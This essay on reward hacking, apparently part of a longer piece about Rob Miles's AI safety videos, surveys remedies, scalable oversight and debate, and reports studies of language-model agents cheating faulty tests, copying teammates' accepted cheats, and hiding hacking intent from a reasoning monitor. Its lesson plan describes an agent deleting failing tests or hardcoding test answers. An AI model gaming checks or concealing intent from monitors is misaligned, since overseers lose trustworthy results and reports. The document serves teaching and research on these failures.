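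A real monitor makes mistakes, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) argues that adding one just creates another reward function that a model can exploit. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) describes an example from an experiment by Baker and colleagues. Their monitor could detect reward hacking by reading a model's written reasoning. When they added the monitor's output to the reward and trained the model heavily, the model kept hacking, but its reasoning no longer showed that it intended to.

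In *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw (2025) proposes rewarding a system for its score while keeping it close to a reference behaviour. For the cleaning robot, the reference could be recordings of human cleaners, who don't tip out bins just to clean up the mess. Laidlaw reports better results than existing methods in realistic tests. However, staying close to the reference could also keep the robot from finding a better way to clean, as with learning to mop safely from a human.

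A trip wire is a weakness that designers leave in deliberately and watch, such as an unlocked copy of the counter that stops the robot if the robot touches it. This detects cheating but doesn't remove the robot's reason to cheat, and a capable robot might recognise the trap.

Reward capping is the easiest remedy to test with numbers. A cap of 5 on the robot's total removes the gain from making messes, since cleaning the existing ones already earns 5. A cap of one point per step would do nothing, because the robot never earns more than that in a step. A cap also doesn't affect the covered-camera case, where the robot chooses between −10 and 0, both below the cap. Choosing the right cap requires knowing how many messes there are. With a cap of 5, the robot can still gain by making two more messes if the office has only three, and it has no reason to clean the last three if the office has eight.

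Miles raised a further problem in 2021: an agent with a capped reward may keep trying to become more certain that it has reached the cap. He imagined an agent that is rewarded for money in a bank account, up to a million dollars. It can never be completely sure it has the million, so it might aim for a billion to be safer, or build more and more machinery to check the balance.

The cleaning robot can have the same difficulty. Suppose the counter misses one cleaned mess in ten and the robot can't see the total. With a cap of 5, cleaning the original five messes gives an expected score of 4.5. Making and cleaning a sixth raises this to 4.87, and a seventh raises it to 4.97. The expected score never reaches 5, so another mess always helps a little. A small time penalty would limit this. At 0.1 points per step, the two steps needed for each extra mess would lose 0.2 points, so the robot would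 gain from a sixth mess but not a seventh. Miles's argument is strongest for an agent whose score includes nothing else, and he presents it as a thought experiment about an idealised maximiser.

### Checking 50 rooms out of 1,000

A person who watched everything the robot did could mark it down for covering its camera or tipping out bins. But Miles points out that if someone has to follow the robot constantly, "you probably should just pay that person to do the cleaning". A robot saves labour only if people can supervise it by checking a small part of its work, which is what Miles means by scalable supervision.

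Amodei and colleagues suggest studying the problem through semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its true reward on only a small share of its attempts but is evaluated on all of them. Suppose the robot cleans 1,000 rooms and each thorough inspection takes 20 minutes. Inspecting every room would take 333 hours, while inspecting 50 would take less than 17.

The robot could learn from those 50 results and ignore the other 950 rooms, but it would learn very slowly. It does better if it can use the inspections to find a signal that is easier to get and predicts their results. In the paper's example, the robot first learns that asking "is the room clean?" approximates a detailed evaluation well, and later that looking for visible dirt is even easier. It can then judge its own work in all 1,000 rooms.

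Scoring the robot on visible dirt, however, allows reward hacking again. If sweeping dirt under a rug takes half as long as removing it, the robot can finish more rooms and score higher by hiding the dirt.

The inspections are meant to prevent this. An inspector who lifts the rug gives the room a low mark, and after enough low marks the robot can learn that visible dirt is a reliable guide only in rooms without rugs. If the robot can choose when to request inspections, it can save them for rooms with rugs. Amodei and colleagues argue that the robot would also avoid hiding messes, because hiding them breaks the connection between visible dirt and the real reward.

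This works only if the inspections find the problem. If the robot hides dirt in 20 of the 1,000 rooms, a random inspection of 50 rooms will miss all 20 about 35% of the time. The inspections must also be unpredictable, or the robot could properly clean the rooms it expects the inspector to visit and hide the dirt elsewhere.

*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* treats limited human time as the central issue. People could eventually understand any one action, but the system takes too many for them to examine each at length. Researchers also use "scalable oversight" for a harder case, which the speaker considers in *Scalable Oversight*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, where models are more expert than the people rating them. More time wouldn't be enough for those people if they can't tell good work from bad.

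Another talk there, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how many proposed solutions rest on the hope that judging work is easier than doing it, especially with help from AI. In 2021, Miles was sceptical of simply having one AI watch another, because if you aren't sure one is safe, you may not be sure about the other either. A narrower watcher might be easier to trust, but he expected a general AI to beat it by doing something the watcher couldn't understand.

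He was more hopeful about debate, in which two AI experts argue opposite sides and a person judges. If the experts disagree about whether a long mathematical proof is valid, the sceptic has to point to a particular step, so the judge can examine that step instead of the whole proof. In the cleaning example, one robot might report that all 1,000 rooms are clean while its opponent tells the inspector to look under the rug in room 312, so the inspector needs to check only that rug. Debate is less useful when the evidence is spread over hundreds of rooms or when the judge can't understand the disputed step. It is still a proposal, and *A quick list of reward hacking interventions* includes it among methods for training high-quality reward models.

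### Reward hacking in current models

Much of the evidence on reward hacking now comes from language models, often in programming, where the tests that a program must pass take the place of the robot's score. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* observes that earlier hacks were usually simple or took a long time to learn, whereas recent models often reason about how people will evaluate them. The cunning robot is a poor illustration of the boat going round in circles but a better one of these models.

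*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closest to the robot scenes. It adapts the AI Safety Gridworlds as text and gives each model a visible reward, while a hidden one measures whether it behaved safely. Without any training on the tasks, leading models scored well on the visible reward and badly on the hidden one in several environments. Reinforcement learning didn't correct this in models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. They found a rewarding strategy and settled on it before they came across the safe one. In the test of whether models allow people to interrupt them, some scored well on the hidden reward by accident, because they had misunderstood the environment.

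Measured rates of reward hacking vary widely. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's o3 for three weeks before its release in 2025 and found reward hacking in about 1–2% of test cases, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reports an average of 57% for seven agents, ranging from 21% for a Kimi model to 76% for a Claude model. An explicit rule in the prompt reduced the average only from 60% to 54%, though it cut GPT-5.4's rate from 62% to 38%. Two language models, one of them GPT-5.4, judged what counted as hacking.

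These figures don't show that models became dozens of times more likely to cheat between 2025 and 2026. *BAITBENCH* deliberately placed shortcuts in its three tasks, while METR's figure comes from different tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, warns against pooling such rates because they depend on the task and on the software around the model. Comparing models within one family is more informative. The survey cites rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, which suggests that the extra training encouraged hacking, at least in that family.

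Vaid's own study, from November 2026, examined whether cheating spreads between agents. It consisted of 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them running the same OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. Agents were instructed not to cheat, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent therefore couldn't pass by working honestly, much as the robot couldn't reach a visible-mess score of 0 by cleaning honestly.

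Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly helped. An AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but the record still showed other agents a method that worked, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw these cheats went on to cheat themselves.

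Warnings from honest teammates were more effective, provided nobody had already accepted the cheat. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one warning and 2 after two warnings. Cheating also varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test every time.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so it is unclear how often cheating would start without help. Cheating did start without help among 100 Google DeepMind agents working on mathematical proofs, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. One agent found a weakness in the proof checker, and the platform automatically saved every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents searching for good techniques found the fraudulent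 proofs.

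## Using the videos in teaching and judging what they achieve

### Audience and funding

Most published figures for Miles's audience cover his whole channel, not just the eight episodes. The notes to *Education & advocacy for AI safety w/ Rob Miles*, an AGI Show podcast interview recorded in November 2023, give the channel 145,000 subscribers and its most popular video about 600,000 views. Other figures probably include his Computerphile videos. In 2021, Greenberg told Miles on Clearer Thinking that some of his videos had close to a million views, more than any video on Miles's own channel had two years later.

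The Long-Term Future Fund, which funds work meant to improve humanity's long-run prospects, gave Miles $39,000 in 2019 and $60,000 in 2020. In 2019 the videos on his own channel averaged about 20,000 views, while his Computerphile videos often passed 100,000. The 20,000 average is probably the best available guide to the series' early audience, since Miles had finished the series only the year before. According to the fund, his channel's average seemed to have grown fivefold by the second grant.

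Oliver Habryka, who wrote up the fund's reasoning for the grants, liked that Miles presented AI safety as a technical problem, kept it out of politics, checked with researchers which ideas needed better explanations, and aimed to interest future researchers rather than the largest possible audience. Views were not the main reason for the grants, though Habryka also wrote that he would not be surprised if more than 15% of the people who had come to the topic in the past year had found it through Miles's channel. This was a guess, and he said he was very unsure what the view counts meant. He saw at least a 5% chance that it was bad for the field to grow at that time, because newcomers might spread bad ideas or make the field harder to coordinate.

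### The 2025 cost-effectiveness study

The most detailed attempt to measure Miles's reach is *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025). GiveWell compares charities by how much good they do per dollar, and Abramovitch and Chen wanted to do the same for YouTube channels about AI safety. They multiplied each video's views by its length and assumed that the average viewer watched 33% of it. This gave 31.6 million viewer minutes for Miles's channel. They guessed that the channel had cost $1 million, or $100,000 a year for ten years.

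Miles replied that YouTube's records showed 46.4 million minutes. If the views and lengths were right, people had watched nearly half of each video rather than a third. Using the study's own script, he estimated another 97.3 million minutes for his Computerphile videos about AI, for a total of 143.7 million. He also put his funding at only about $300,000, a figure from an AI research tool. Chen answered that the $1 million was meant to include the value of Miles's unpaid time.

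More than two thirds of the larger total comes from Computerphile, so it is even less informative about the series than the channel's figure. As a rough illustration, if each of the eight episodes lasted ten minutes and had 100,000 views, and viewers watched half of each episode on average, the series would account for 4 million minutes, less than a tenth of the time people have spent on the channel.

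Abramovitch and Chen then adjusted the minutes for quality:

$$\text{adjusted minutes} = \text{views} \times \text{length} \times \text{share watched} \times Q_a \times Q_f \times Q_m$$

Here *Qₐ* is how much the audience matters, *Q_f* is how well the video conveys its message, and *Qₘ* is how far the rater agrees with that message. The study rates every other video against the average Miles video, so his *Q_f* is 1 by definition, and the study gives no evidence that his explanations work.

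The audience score has a different problem, which is how its sample was chosen. Abramovitch asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers they watched or liked. All of them mentioned Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. Largely for this reason, the study gave his audience a weight of 12, against 4 for Rational Animations. But Abramovitch found about 46 of the 50 at Mox, a San Francisco venue, and at a gathering called Taco Tuesday, and the other four already worked in AI safety. He accepted that this biased the sample towards people in San Francisco and in AI safety.

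Michaël Trazzi, who runs one of the other channels in the study, objected that Miles comes to mind first because he was the earliest AI safety YouTuber and one of the few to appear on camera. He also questioned whether "these people watch Miles" implies "the people who watch Miles are like these". I don't think calculations based on viewer minutes answer that second objection.

 

Three careers out of 50 people is still some evidence that the videos can change what a viewer does, but it doesn't show how often this happens, because people who watched a video and forgot about it were unlikely to be at Mox.

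None of these numbers measures learning. A commenter on the study who makes interactive training videos pointed out that YouTube offers no data on whether viewers understood, and suggested asking people the same question before and after. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that informs the public about such risks, described before-and-after surveys in which an average of 22% of people lastingly changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk after seeing an article or other media item. Such surveys are better than counting minutes watched, but someone can come to fear AI without being able to explain why a robot would cover its own camera.

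### What Miles wanted from YouTube

Miles argues that people under-report how much they learn from videos. In conversation they cite the most respectable source they can get away with, so someone who watched a video about a book will mention the book. He told Clearer Thinking that this makes YouTube a neglected way to communicate research, though using it somewhat lowers the communicator's status. He may well be right, but the same habit makes his influence hard to check, since a viewer who cites the "Concrete Problems" paper sounds like someone who has read it.

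Miles was less satisfied with what happened after people watched. Many viewers enjoyed the videos and might have done more, but they saw no obvious next step and moved on. He therefore set up a discussion server, which had about a hundred members in 2021. A bot named Stampy brought in questions from the YouTube comments, members drafted answers, and the bot posted an answer once enough members had approved it. Members whose own answers had been approved had more say. A teacher could similarly read the comments under an episode before showing it, to see what viewers found confusing.

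### Use in courses

MAIA, a student group at MIT, runs a course whose fifth week, *Control & Scalable Oversight*, covers the same problem as part 5 of the series. That week's "further readings", listed below the core and recommended ones, include three Miles videos from outside the series: the 2017 stop button film, a 2019 video on how a system can keep improving once it is better than any teacher, and a 2024 explainer on AI control, which means preventing catastrophe even if a model is working against its overseers. The core readings for *Outer Alignment*, the week on reward problems, are one article about agents that exploit badly specified goals and three pieces about language models.

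Other courses teach the same problems with different materials. Simon Fraser University's *Concrete AI Safety Problems* is based on the 2016 paper and keeps its cleaning-robot example. Caldwell, Kwak and Rivera made their own videos on reward hacking and side effects for Stanford's introductory AI course, as part of *The AI Alignment Problem*. BlueDot Impact's 2023 unit, *Reward misspecification and instrumental convergence*, uses articles. A spring 2026 lecture at the University of Illinois uses the example of a pinball program that learned to nudge the table forever, so that the ball kept rolling back and forth over one scoring switch.

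These courses suggest that teachers still cover the problems in the series more than they assign the videos. But the sample is small, and a teacher can show a short video in class without putting it on a reading list.

### Are invented scenes a good way to teach?

Miles worries that his examples sound silly. He also worries that any specific example is probably wrong, because a system that searches for the best way to reach its goal is unlikely to choose the way its critic thought of.

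The second worry matters more for teaching. A learner who remembers only the vase may conclude that the designer should have mentioned the vase. In the interview, Greenberg avoided this problem with an example that Miles liked. A system asked to increase the number in a bank account might break the law, hurt people, hack the bank, or take out a huge loan that raises the balance and the debt together. Even if no single item on this list is a good prediction, the list shows that many strategies raise the number, that the owner would reject most of them, and that nothing in the goal rules them out.

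A documented case avoids both worries because the system really did it. Laidlaw began his 2025 research talk with the boat that went round in circles, and said of reward hacking that "you kind of know it when you see it". But an invented case is easier for learners to change. They can double the robot's time penalty or move the vase and work out what happens. It makes sense to use the invented scene to work out the mechanism and a real case to show that it occurs in real systems.

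### "Too clever to be so stupid"

Newcomers often object that the machine in these scenes is supposed to be highly intelligent, yet it badly misunderstands a simple request. Miles called this a very natural reaction. He replied that the agent's goal is code that a developer wrote, not an English sentence that the agent hears and interprets. Nobody knew how to write code that tells a system to listen to a person, use everything it knows to work out what they meant, and do it.

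The reply is that a robot can understand a wish without acting on it. The tea robot could know that its owner loves the vase and still knock it over, because the vase doesn't affect its score.

The first half of the reply now looks dated, because people give today's language models goals in English and the models usually work out what was meant, including much that nobody mentioned. Researchers have largely stopped writing reward functions by hand for such systems. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, Anca Dragan recalls that her field used to pretend a perfect reward function "falls from the sky", and then turned to learning the reward from human feedback. Students who have used a chatbot will not believe a teacher who tells them in 2026 that computers take everything literally.

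The second half of the reply holds up better. Training still rewards whatever earns a high score, even when the score comes from human ratings or a set of tests, and BlueDot Impact notes that learning from human preferences can still produce a misspecified reward. Models that can read and explain a rule against cheating sometimes cheat anyway, as they did in the experiments with faulty tests. The objection is right that a clever system would understand the request, but wrong to assume that it would therefore carry it out as intended. An updated version of Miles's reply might be that training still relies on a score, even though the instructions are now in English.

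### From the robot to a software agent

Most of the robot scenes have a reasonable equivalent for a language model working as an agent on a computer. The examples in the middle column are invented.

| Robot scene | Software version | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks a vase to save time | Deletes another team's files to free up disk space | A backup may undo the damage |
| Covers its camera | Deletes the tests that its program fails | The agent may be breaking an explicit instruction |
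| Makes messes to clean up | Splits one customer complaint into five and closes them all | Records may reveal the trick |
| Puts a wet mop in a socket | Tries an unfamiliar command on a live database | The agent has probably read about the danger |

The comparison in the last row is the weakest because the mopping robot starts out knowing nothing about electricity, whereas a language model has been trained on many warnings before it does any work. The model's accidents are therefore less likely to come from pure ignorance.

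The scenes can also lead learners to think that a chatbot collects points during a conversation. The robot earns points as it cleans, but a language model is normally scored during training. Once people are using it, there may be no score at all, and the model acts on the habits it learned in training.

### A suggested one-hour lesson

This lesson plan is an untested suggestion. Learners make predictions before they watch anything, so that they have something to compare with the video.

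1. **Opening question (5 minutes).** A robot knows that its owner loves a vase, but its score counts only tea and time. Will it go round the vase? Everyone writes down an answer and a reason.
2. **Write a reward function (10 minutes).** Each group writes a scoring rule for a robot that washes dishes, using numbers.
3. **Break it (10 minutes).** Groups swap rules and look for the behaviour that scores highest, whether or not the owner would like it.
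4. **Watch and compare (15 minutes).** Part 3, on reward hacking, suits this exercise best. The teacher should check its length first. The nine-minute Computerphile film is an alternative for a class that wants all five problems.
5. **Redo the task for a software agent (15 minutes).** The agent has to repair a program that fails three of its ten tests.
6. **Closing question (5 minutes).** Learners answer a new version of the opening question, with a different object and a different task.

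For the third step, suppose a group gives the robot 3 points for every clean plate on the rack and takes off 1 point per minute. There are six dirty plates in the sink, which take four minutes each to wash, and 20 clean ones in the cupboard, which take 15 seconds each to move. Washing the dirty plates scores −6 and moving the clean ones to the rack scores 55, so the robot moves the clean plates and leaves the dirty ones in the sink.

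In the fifth step, the agent is scored on the percentage of tests it passes, so it can raise its score by deleting the three tests it fails and passing seven out of seven. Learners can add an instruction in English, such as "don't change the tests". Even if the agent obeys, it can still write a program that recognises the three test inputs and returns the expected answers without doing the calculation. The class can then discuss whether a better instruction would be enough, or whether someone also needs to run tests that the agent hasn't seen.

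Comparing the opening and closing answers gives the teacher some evidence of learning, but it can't show whether the video or the exercises produced it. A teacher with two classes could show the video to one and give the other a written explanation of the same length, then ask both classes a new question a week later.
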